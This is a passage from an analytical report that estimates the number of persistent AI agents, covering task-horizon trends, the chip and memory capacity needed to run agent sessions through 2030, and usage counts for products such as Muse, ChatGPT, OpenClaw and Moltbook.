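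The success rate is a harder problem. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50 per cent is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95 or 99 per cent. METR replies that its 50 and 80 per cent trends are very similar, so it expects similar trends at higher success rates. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt this. If we fit METR's type of curve to the success rates for the two groups of tasks, placing them at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50 per cent horizon doubles every five months, from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, but the 80 per cent horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes.

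This is a crude fit with only two points per month, and it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder work. But the result agrees with Naam's finding that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend. Agents left alone for months need to be reliable, and reliability may be improving more slowly than the length of task that agents can sometimes complete.

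### One session or a lasting agent

Even a perfect horizon test would measure a model that starts fresh and stops when the task is done. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* compares today's models to a consultant you can hire only once, who reads the previous consultants' notes, does a limited amount of work and is then replaced. METR itself counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, however long the agent stays active.

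Most always-on agents don't need to work for long stretches without help. Checking email, comparing prices and chasing refunds are short jobs with notes kept in between, and models have been able to handle jobs of that length since 2025. Owners need high reliability on ten-minute tasks and some way to correct errors. The number of always-on agents in 2030 therefore doesn't depend on models being able to complete tasks that take a month or a year.

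In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) points out that companies spend heavily on training models to use particular programs, such as a web browser or Excel. He argues that models able to learn on the job wouldn't need this training, and that if models can't learn that way, general intelligence is not close. Even so, it can be cheaper to teach a common skill once, in training, than to have every copy learn it separately. But no company will train a model on one owner's suppliers or family, so an agent has to rely on its notes for those, and the notes can become less reliable over time.

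### When agents might reach the bar

To count as generally competent, an agent must match the median skilled adult on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks. Progress in software is weak evidence of how agents perform in their weakest areas, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent could do a week of programming and still be below the median at negotiating or choosing what to research.

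If the last kind of work needed to reach 90 per cent has a horizon 100 times shorter than that of software, GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon on software corresponds to 24 minutes on that work, and reaching 40 hours there takes 6.6 doublings. The table counts from September 2026. The last column adds two doublings because it assumes that the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview.

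| Doubling time | A week's work at 50 per cent success | A week's work at 80 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's November update) | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 5 months (rough fit to OpenAI's data) | Mid-2029 | Spring 2030 |
| 7 months (trend from 2019 to 2025) | Summer 2030 | Autumn 2031 |

Matching people probably requires a success rate between the two, because people also fail and METR counts only their successful attempts. If the trends hold, a model will most likely reach that level in 2029 or 2030. If the kind of acceleration METR found at Anthropic continues, it could happen in 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but such a system could still be below the human median in many other kinds of work.

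The factor of 100 is a guess, and each further factor of ten would add one to two years. A later date is also likely if the 80 per cent horizon keeps growing as slowly as it seems to have grown at OpenAI, or if judgement improves more slowly than programming because it is hard to score. Agents must also pass the delayed memory tests, but with today's notebooks they already come close.

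## How many agents the hardware could run

Every step an agent takes needs a chip in a data centre, so the supply of chips sets an upper limit on the number of agents, whatever people want. The number of agent sessions that the available chips can run at the same moment is the concurrent capacity:

concurrent capacity = number of chips × sessions per chip

Sales figures give a fair idea of the number of chips. The number of sessions each chip can run is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the model, how much text each session holds and how fast users expect a reply.

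### Epoch AI's estimate for 2027

The most direct estimate is Epoch AI's, from October 2026. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise the method:

1. Project how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. HBM is the fast memory attached to AI chips, and its supply limits how many of those chips companies can make.
2. Convert the memory into a number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300.
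3. Multiply by the number of sessions that one GB300 can run at once. A session here is one continuously running copy of a model like those behind Claude Code, Codex or Muse.

The hardware could run 33 to 171 million sessions of a top model, according to the abstract of Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The number depends on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million sessions for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, on the same hardware.

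Li and Bye express their main result as the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A session that never stops runs 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. Dividing by 4.2 gives 33 to 167 million sessions, which matches the abstract apart from rounding. By the same conversion, 1.9 billion sessions equal about 8 billion workers. The conversion accounts only for hours, and an agent may do a person's full day of work in an hour or do nothing useful in that time.

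These figures are closer to a ceiling than a forecast. They are calculated as if all the memory ends up in working data centres and every chip runs agents. But construction often runs late, and companies also need chips to train models and answer ordinary chats. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20 per cent of the computing power serves paying customers, an assumption they call conservative.

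### Why memory sets the limit

A model handles a request in two stages. It first processes all the tokens in the prompt in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. It then produces its reply one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must read the model's weights and the session's whole cache from memory. Many sessions can share one reading of the weights, but each has its own cache.

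Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) supplies the numbers for a worked example. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes (GB). Its cache needs about 35 kilobytes per token. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has 20,700 GB of fast memory and can read 576,000 GB per second. Suppose each session holds 262,000 tokens:

- The cache takes 262,000 × 35 kilobytes, or about 9.2 GB per session.
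- The rack has room for (20,700 − 500) ÷ 9.2, or about 2,200 sessions. That is 30 per chip.
- With its memory full, the rack needs 20,700 ÷ 576,000 of a second, or 36 milliseconds, to read everything once. Each session therefore gets at most 28 tokens per second.

Epoch AI assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens per second, so the rack would have to run fewer sessions than its memory could hold. A small draft model can generate several tokens for the large model to check in a single pass, which makes token generation about three times as fast. But in the 111 real test runs that Epoch AI compared with its calculations, the chips read memory at only about 30 per cent of their advertised speed, which roughly cancels out that gain.

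Long prompts also require a lot of arithmetic if the model has to process them from the beginning. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6 at a total of 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. At 35 tokens per second each, that is enough for 570 million simultaneous sessions with the shorter prompts or 14 million with the longer ones.

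Caching avoids most of this arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from cached prompts. In *AgentX* (2026), a benchmark described by Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, the share is above 95 per cent. But the cache takes up memory, so memory becomes the scarcer resource.

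### Measuring chips by the agents they can run

Manufacturers usually rate AI chips by calculations per second, which is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 cached tokens and adds about 1,000 new ones.

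Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the capacity of all the AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times in the year ending in the second quarter of 2026, while their capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6 times. An article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1 and attributes most of the growth to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Blackwell chips provided 73 per cent of the capacity for agents but only half of the capacity for arithmetic. One GB300, a Blackwell chip, can serve eight times as many agent requests as an H200, an older Nvidia chip.

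The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against a newer model, Kimi K3, a GB300's measured throughput was about half the modelled figure. Halving the estimate for 2027 would leave 17 to 86 million sessions. That correction is probably too large, because the 2027 estimate draws on benchmarks of models running on real chips, which already reflect some of the shortfall. The shortfall has little effect on the growth rate unless it is much larger for new chips than for old ones.

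Growth is likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so new supply is growing more slowly than total capacity did. The next chip generation should also bring a smaller gain, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's VR200 to serve only 2.2 times as many requests as a GB300. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gives Nvidia's own, far higher figure of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on coding agents. That figure is a best case on a workload Nvidia chose, and it measures throughput per unit of power instead of per chip, so 2.2 is the safer number for a forecast.

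### Why earlier estimates differ

Before there were many AI agents, *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, estimated how many generally intelligent systems could run at once soon after the first was built. It used several methods because nobody knew how much computing such a system would need. For scale, it compared adding a hundred million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, to nearly doubling the country's full-time workforce of 135 million.

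In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario about fast AI progress, predicted that the world's AI chips would grow from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s to 100 million by the end of 2027. It also predicted that the leading company would use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies of its best model, each thinking at 50 times human speed. All of that company's computing power could run about 17 million copies. Epoch AI's figure of 33 to 171 million is higher, but the 17 million would run on one company's chips and each copy would do far more per hour. A chip can also serve fewer copies when each runs faster.

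Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for OpenAI used token counts instead of memory. It divided the tokens OpenAI could produce in a day by the number a human worker processes in a day, according to Fighter's World in *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?*. The human figure is the weak point of this method, because people don't work in tokens and an agent may reread the same prompt a hundred times to do something a person would do after one look.

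01.me's March 2026 blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimated that existing chips could support only about 6.8 million AI employees, each working 40 hours a week. If their shifts were spread evenly, they would need 1.6 million simultaneous sessions. Epoch AI's range is higher partly because it includes chips that would ship through 2027, but three years of chip production can't easily explain a twentyfold difference at the low end. Assumptions about the model and its workload must account for much of the rest, as they do for the gap between Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

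### From sessions to agents

An agent that works for half an hour a day leaves its share of the chip free for other agents the rest of the time. If agents take turns perfectly, the number that the hardware can support is

supportable stock = concurrent capacity ÷ duty cycle

Hardware that can run 100 million sessions at once could support 5 billion agents if each had a duty cycle of 2 per cent, or 29 minutes a day. Li and Bye's conversion to full-time workers uses the same formula, with a duty cycle of 40 hours out of the 168 in a week, or 24 per cent.

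Neither Meta nor OpenAI has published duty cycles for its agents. The example agent in New York wakes 26 times a day, which gives an idea of the range.

| What the agent does | Time using a model per day | Duty cycle | Agents per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 checks of 10 seconds | 4 minutes | 0.3% | 330 |
| 26 checks of one minute | 26 minutes | 1.8% | 55 |
| 26 runs that all reach the 10-minute limit | 4 hours 20 minutes | 18% | 5.5 |
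| A 40-hour working week | 5 hours 43 minutes on average | 24% | 4.2 |
| Nonstop work | 24 hours | 100% | 1 |

The indirect evidence suggests that low duty cycles are normal for assistants and high ones for agents in the middle of a job. Most AI tools spend their time waiting for a person's next command, according to 01.me. A coding agent hardly waits while it works. In AgentPerf, a benchmark that counts how many coding agents a system can serve at once, the median simulated delay for a tool call is one second, according to NVIDIA. Browsing probably involves longer waits, because web pages are slow and some steps need the owner's approval. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) measures model time and tool-waiting time separately, so better data may come soon.

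Counting model calls avoids having to guess the duty cycle. Suppose each of the New York agent's 26 daily wake-ups takes ten calls, for a total of 260 a day, and each call produces 1,000 tokens. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate implies that the Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025 could handle 1.7 trillion calls a day, enough for 6.6 billion such agents on Kimi K2.6. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the same chips could support about 170 million. So even before Muse and Dots existed, there was enough hardware to give a simple inbox-watching agent to everyone who might want one, provided that prompts were short and the chips were used for nothing else.

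Real agents can't spread their work perfectly evenly over the day. If they all worked between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. in a single time zone, the chips would have to handle the whole day's work in 13 hours, and the number of agents they could support would drop by almost half. The problem is smaller because owners live in different time zones and some jobs can wait until night.

Idle agents can also occupy memory. The formula assumes that an agent's cache leaves the chip's fast memory between wake-ups. If the 9.2 GB cache in the earlier example stayed there all day, the agent would take up as much memory as one that worked nonstop. A provider can delete the cache and process the prompt again at the next wake-up, or move it to slower storage. Either option uses few resources for a fresh session of 5,000 tokens. An agent that brings its full history to every wake-up uses far more, so agents that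 rely on short notes need fewer chips as well as fewer tokens.

### Growth to 2030

In its May article, Epoch AI projected that capacity to run a model of fixed size would grow 3.4-fold a year until 2032. That is close to the 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022 that Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and there are good reasons to expect slower growth than Epoch AI projected.

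The first limit is chip supply. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025. They therefore can't get much more by outbidding other buyers, and making more requires more factories. Micron, one of the few companies that make HBM, expects memory shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028, Tom's Hardware reports. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel predicts that by 2030 the main constraint will be the supply of machines from ASML, which makes the most advanced equipment for printing chips.

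Money is another limit. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, citing Epoch AI, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, for computing capacity to grow 3.4 times a year, spending would have to grow 2.3 times a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were due to invest about $600 billion in 2026, so their spending would reach $16 trillion a year by 2030. Capacity growth of 2.2 times a year would need about $2.9 trillion, which is enormous but conceivable. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects the market for AI accelerator chips alone to approach $1.5 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Sees AI Inference Boom Fueling $1.5T Demand*, though her forecast is probably on the high side because AMD sells those chips.

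The electricity figures support the same conclusion. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that in January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts. According to Heffernan, energy efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, if computing capacity grew 3.4-fold a year for five years, power demand would exceed 1,000 gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. If capacity grew 2.2-fold a year, demand would reach about 120 gigawatts. Patel argues that the United States can supply the power AI needs, which is more plausible at 120 gigawatts than at 1,000.

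These calculations count arithmetic operations, and agent capacity has recently grown faster than those have, so the results are somewhat too pessimistic. Still, growth of about 2.2 times a year after 2027 seems a reasonable middle case. A fall in investment or a disruption to chip production in Taiwan could reduce it to 1.5 times. The table starts from the 33 to 171 million sessions for 2027 and applies each rate for three years. Its last two columns assume that always-on agents get 10 per cent of the capacity, half the share that Li and Bye allocate to all paying customers.

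| Yearly growth after 2027 | Sessions at the end of 2030 | Always-on agents at a 2% duty cycle | Always-on agents at a 20% duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 110 to 580 million | 550 million to 2.9 billion | 55 to 290 million |
| 2.2 times | 350 million to 1.8 billion | 1.8 to 9.1 billion | 175 to 910 million |
| 3.4 times | 1.3 to 6.7 billion | 6.5 to 34 billion | 650 million to 3.4 billion |

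These numbers are for agents running on models that need as much hardware as the best models of 2026. If most agents used a model that needs as little hardware as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the numbers would be at least ten times higher. If the best models of 2030 need more memory per session, the hardware will be able to run fewer agents on them. The 10 per cent share is a guess, and doubling it would double the last two columns.

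### Is demand outgrowing supply?

Agents can use only the capacity that other users haven't taken. In May, Epoch AI compared supply, which was growing 3.4-fold a year, with two indicators of demand: the number of tokens Google processed and an outside estimate for all providers. Both indicators were growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold each year, and even if capacity were five times demand, the surplus would disappear in 18 months.

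Supply may already have been short for some uses. Epoch AI estimated existing demand, at current prices, at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The top figure assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as some Apple engineers are allowed to. The Blackwell chips could meet that demand if prompts were short, but not if they were 128,000 tokens long. Anthropic had begun to reduce quotas at busy times and offer incentives for using its models at other hours. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still said that demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

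The tenfold figure probably overstates the growth in work for the chips, because it counts tokens from small and large models together, and cached tokens take far less arithmetic than new ones. Demand would also shrink if prices rose. Li and Bye also take seriously the opposite risk, that the chips shipped through 2027 could leave a glut if businesses can't find enough useful work for agents.

A shortage would affect owners through price. Li and Bye calculate that selling 20 per cent of the capacity at current list prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Spread over 20 per cent of their sessions, that implies between $9 and $92 per hour of continuous work by a top model. An agent with a 2 per cent duty cycle works 175 hours a year and would cost roughly $1,500 to $16,000. Few households would pay that, so free or cheap agents need smaller models, shorter prompts or much lower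 prices.

Prices may well fall that far. Stewart reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has dropped about 47 per cent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, since 2023. But Louis Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models reason for longer and use more tokens. Both findings can be true, because the saving depends on the quality an owner wants. Checking an inbox doesn't get harder from year to year, so an owner who is happy with last year's quality will pay less and less, while one who always wants the best model may see no saving.

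Epoch AI expects a shortage to work in much the same way, with everyday users moving to smaller models while the largest go to the most valuable work, such as programming. Always-on agents can adapt better than most software because they can check less often, do some jobs at night and call a large model only for difficult steps. A shortage is therefore more likely to weaken them than to eliminate them. It is even less likely to reduce the widest count, which includes chatbots with a memory, because these use almost no hardware until their owners open them.

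Hardware is more likely to limit the number of persistent generally intelligent agents. The first to qualify will probably need a top model for most of their work, and people will want to give them full-time jobs. If these agents get 10 per cent of the capacity and each works 40 hours a week, the chips shipped through 2027 could support 14 to 72 million of them. If capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, that becomes about 150 to 760 million by the end of 2030, and businesses could plausibly want more. If a model that needs little compute is good enough before then, the limit rises into the billions.

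## How many persistent agents exist now

No register of AI agents exists. Companies publish user figures, security firms count requests to the websites they protect, and other firms report tokens or installations. None of them counts separately kept memories, so every figure has to be converted into an estimate of persistent agents.

### Assistants that remember their users

ChatGPT dominates the broadest count, which covers assistants that keep memories. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September and again in early December. That is more than the billion monthly users ChatGPT had in June, when OpenAI still published monthly figures, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

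Some weekly ChatGPT users don't have an assistant that keeps a memory, because they switch memory off or use ChatGPT without logging in. Others only ask it to write or explain things, so their assistants take no outside action and don't count as active. OpenAI publishes neither share. But the weekly figure also leaves out rival assistants and people who open ChatGPT only once or twice a month. Someone who uses two assistants has two memories. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers in November, without separating consumers from businesses.

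OpenAI's tools for longer jobs, Codex and ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million weekly users in September, Business Standard reports. Codex alone had about 5 million in June, but the two figures cover different products, so they don't show sevenfold growth. Most of these users probably use ordinary ChatGPT too, so adding them to the 1.2 billion would count many people twice. The 35 million figure is more useful for estimating how many people already give an agent work with several steps.

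### Muse and Dots

Muse offers the best evidence on always-on agents, because Meta and outside analysts have both published figures.

| Measure of Muse | Figure | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who give it at least one prompt a week | More than 3 million | Around 1 October |
| People who use it in some way each week | More than 4 million | Around 1 October |
| People who use it on a given day | 2.5 million | 16 October |
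| Downloads since launch | 10.9 million | Mid-October |
| Accounts | More than 10 million | 21 October |

The weekly figures come from internal data seen by The Information (*Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*). The daily figure and the downloads are Sensor Tower estimates reported in UA.News' *Meta’s Muse reached 10.2 million downloads in the US in 40 days*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the last figure on an earnings call. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* describes it as the number of people who have started using Muse, while Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* describes it as the number who have set up accounts. Zuckerberg also said that around 25 per cent of users use Muse daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. A quarter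 of 10 million is 2.5 million, which agrees with Sensor Tower's daily estimate.

The number of agents that acted in the past 30 days is lower than the account total, since some people sign up and never return, and higher than the daily total, which leaves out people who didn't use Muse that day. Sensor Tower also found that 23 per cent of American users were still using the app 14 days after installing it. But people can also reach Muse through its website or WhatsApp, and an agent may keep tracking a refund for an owner who hasn't opened the app in weeks. The share of agents that remain active must therefore be higher than 23 per cent, though nobody outside Meta knows by how much.

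Growth since October is also uncertain. Downloads rose from 2.8 million after two weeks to 10.9 million after 40 days, or by about 310,000 a day. Some of that growth came from advertising. Meta devoted 39 per cent of its advertising spending to Muse in October, up from 23 per cent in September, and it can't keep increasing a promotion that large. But Muse was available only in the United States and Canada until late November, when it launched in Britain, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026).

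OpenAI has not published how many people use Dots. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, and most of them can probably have a dot now that Dots expanded to the $20-a-month Plus plan in December, but many will not have tried one yet. At companies where dots are on by default, a dot that nobody has connected to anything may take no action, in which case it doesn't count toward the total.

### OpenClaw installations

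There is no central register of OpenClaw agents, so security firms scan for them by contacting addresses across the internet and counting the machines that respond as OpenClaw would.

| Date in 2026 | Scanner | Instances found |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | More than 21,000 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, later 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives the January figure, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the 40,214. The other two come from CyberDesserts (2026), *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, which warns that the fall after February does not show that half the agents disappeared. A scan finds only machines open to the public internet, and many owners had closed off that access after security warnings. The scans never counted agents on well-protected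 home computers.

Scan results also differ because people search with different criteria. At the RSAC 2026 security conference, a Cato Networks executive searched Censys's data live and found almost 500,000 instances, up from 230,000 a week earlier, according to Claw Times. The higher count is eight times the March figure from Censys. CyberDesserts counted only machines that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and recently checked, so its figure is safer.

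Tencent's cloud service gives a rough idea of how many agents a scan misses. It had passed 100,000 OpenClaw users by early March, according to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026), but the scan on 31 March found only about 14,000 instances there, or about one in seven. If that ratio held everywhere, 63,070 visible instances would mean about 450,000 in total. This estimate could be too high because some of Tencent's users had probably stopped using OpenClaw by the end of March, or too low because agents on home computers are harder to find than agents on cloud servers.

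Download counts are even less helpful for estimating the number of agents. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reports 4.7 million downloads in a single week. Despite the title, that need not mean 4.7 million people, because downloads of open-source software usually include updates and automatic installations, and one developer can account for dozens.

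### Registered and active agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for OpenClaw agents, is the clearest case of registered agents far outnumbering real ones. In late January the security firm Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Anyone could register millions of agents with a short program, and the site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI system. The Daily Wire reports that a single Wiz researcher, Gal Nagli, had registered about 500,000 of the registered agents. The homepage later displayed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

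In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented on Moltbook at least once between 27 January and 6 October, about 12 per cent of the 1.5 million. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch, then fell by more than 90 per cent. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 active agents by 29 March. If the two data sets are comparable, only about 5 per cent of Moltbook's active agents first posted or commented in the six months after that.

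People may have written many of these posts or told their agents to write them. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate these cases by timing. An OpenClaw agent left to itself wakes at set intervals, typically of four hours or more on Moltbook, so its posts should be evenly spaced. Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

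for each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. If an agent's posts are four hours apart on average and the gaps have a standard deviation of one hour, the result is 0.25. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. By that rule 15.3 per cent were autonomous and 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, with the rest unclear.

The method can misclassify accounts in both directions. An autonomous agent that wakes every four hours but posts only when it finds something interesting will have irregular gaps, while a person's simple script on a timer will have perfectly regular ones. Li could partly check the method because Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after the security breach, and every agent needed a new log-in before it could return. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first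 six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. One would expect this if people were paying attention to the irregular accounts.

Three-quarters of the Moltbook accounts that had looked autonomous never reappeared during the two-week study. The agents may have kept working for their owners elsewhere, since Moltbook was only a side activity. But an agent that nobody watches can also stop because its log-in expires and nobody renews it. Always-on agents may therefore stop running whether or not their owners still want them.

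### Traffic to websites

Three security companies, HUMAN Security, DataDome and Akamai, publish figures for automated visits. Each has data only on the sites it protects. Each also sells bot-control services, so it benefits when customers think agent traffic matters.

HUMAN's count of agent requests, which excludes crawlers, was about eight times as high in October as in August, according to Search Engine Journal. Muse made 59 per cent of the October requests, and three OpenAI products made about 30 per cent.

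DataDome's headline figure is far bigger and much less relevant. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from what it calls AI agents in the third quarter, but two Meta crawlers made half of them, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*. Browser-using agents, the category that includes Muse, made 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1 per cent of the quarter's monthly average.

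A request is a single action, such as loading a page, and the number per agent varies widely. In its first 12 days of full availability, Muse made 29.1 million requests to DataDome's sites, or 2.4 million a day. That daily traffic could come from 2.4 million agents loading one page each, or from fewer than 50,000 agents each comparing televisions across 50 pages. Meta's internal data for about the same time showed more than 4 million weekly users, so most Muse agents probably visited no DataDome site on a typical day.

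Counting requests also leaves out the most common job of always-on agents, which is checking an inbox. An agent can do this through a connector 26 times a day without ever visiting a shop's website. Some agents that do visit websites are hard to recognise, since half of Muse's requests to DataDome's sites on 10 November carried no signature.

Market shares can mislead too. In HUMAN's data, the share of Perplexity's Comet fell from 41 per cent in August to 3.6 per cent in October, but its requests fell by only about 30 per cent. The rest of the drop in share came from the growth of Muse and OpenAI's agents.

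DataDome found that Muse's traffic rose and fell over the day as people's activity does, instead of following a schedule, so most of Muse's browsing probably starts with a request from its owner. A count of always-on agents that included only those that had started a job by themselves in the past month would be lower than a count of every active Muse agent.

Akamai (2026) reported that agents' visits fell in nearly every industry after the Black Friday sales of 2025, even as total AI bot traffic grew 1.42-fold. Akamai blames websites that don't give agents precise enough product information. The end of the shopping season is a simpler explanation, because about 60 per cent of the agent requests that HUMAN sees go to online shops. The same explanation would apply this winter, so a drop in January 2027 would be poor evidence that people had abandoned their agents.

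### Tokens

On OpenRouter, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August and people used 1.4 trillion, measured as seven-day averages, according to Tom's Hardware. Agents had overtaken people only in February. But more than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens were reread from a cache, so at most 1.1 trillion were new. That is less than the human total, though some of the human tokens were presumably cached too.

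The figures depend on how OpenRouter classifies its customers' access keys. It scores each key on seven signals, including how often the model calls tools and the time between requests, and labels it agentic, human or mixed. One key may belong to someone with a single assistant or to a company with thousands of coding sessions that keep no memory.

Token counts are good evidence that agents are doing more work, but they add almost nothing to an estimate of how many agents there are. Even if all these tokens came from persistent agents, the number of agents would be very uncertain. A daily average of 7.3 trillion tokens could supply 2.8 million copies of the example agent in New York if each carried its full history, or 140 million if each started afresh at every wake-up. OpenRouter's data also probably leave out Muse and Dots, which run on their own makers' models.

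### Agents at work

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, reports that the average business in its index had five agents in February 2025 and 13 in April 2026. The average grew 7 per cent a month, according to OODA Loop's *Agentic AI workforce is more than doubling year on year, says Salesforce*. At that rate, it would reach 22 by the end of 2026.

The index includes only customers that had agents running in every month of the period. This excludes businesses that tried agents and gave up, and those that started late with one or two, so the average describes committed early adopters. In a McKinsey survey cited by Tom's Hardware, 40 per cent of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. These percentages do not show how many agents each organisation runs.

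Salesforce also counts agents differently. One of its agents might be a configured program that handles returns for a whole shop. Under the rule used here, that program could count as zero, one or 100,000 agents, depending on what it remembers. Many such agents act only when a customer writes to them, so they belong only in the widest count, if in any.

### Who uses agents, and for what

The largest study of how people use agents, by Harvard University and Perplexity, examined anonymous data from Comet's desktop users between 9 July and 22 October 2025. According to ZDNet Korea, the data covered millions of users, and the researchers classified the occupations of 100,000 randomly chosen users and every instruction given by 100,000 agent users.

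Productivity made up 36 per cent of the instructions, learning and research 21 per cent, media and entertainment 16 per cent and shopping 10 per cent. Just over half were for personal use. People in digital technology were the largest occupational group, at 28 per cent of agent users. Use was higher in countries with higher incomes and more years of schooling.

People who got Comet on its first day were twice as likely to use the agent as those who joined on 2 October, and they gave it nine times as many instructions. They also spent about five times as many days in the study, which may explain part of the difference in instructions. Whatever the cause, multiplying an early user's activity by a later, larger number of users would exaggerate how much agents do.

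Comet's assistant works on request, so these people had at most an assistant with memory. The tasks people give agents have also changed as agents have reached a wider public. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and more than a quarter of its users have shopped with it, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*. The Comet study is better evidence of who adopts agents first than of how people will use them in 2030.

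### An estimate for the end of 2026

The estimates below are this report's own. The low and high values are judgements, and the true number has perhaps a four-in-five chance of falling between them.

The main unknown for memory-keeping assistants is the share of ChatGPT users who have memory turned on and whose assistant has used an outside tool in the past month.

| Memory-keeping assistants | Low | Central | High |
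|---|---|---|---|
| People who use ChatGPT in a month | 1.2 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Share with memory and a recent outside action | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| ChatGPT assistants that count | 300 million | 650 million | 1.2 billion |
| Other companies' assistants | 100 million | 350 million | 1 billion |
| Total | 400 million | 1 billion | 2.2 billion |

The Muse estimate starts from 10 million accounts on 21 October, 71 days before the end of the year. If sign-ups run at half the earlier download rate of 310,000 a day, Muse will have about 21 million accounts by then, nearly a quarter of them less than a month old. Counting most of these newer accounts and somewhat over a third of the older ones as active gives roughly 50 per cent, or 10.5 million agents. The low case assumes sign-ups at a quarter of the download rate and 35 per cent of accounts active, and the high case assumes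 the full rate and 70 per cent.

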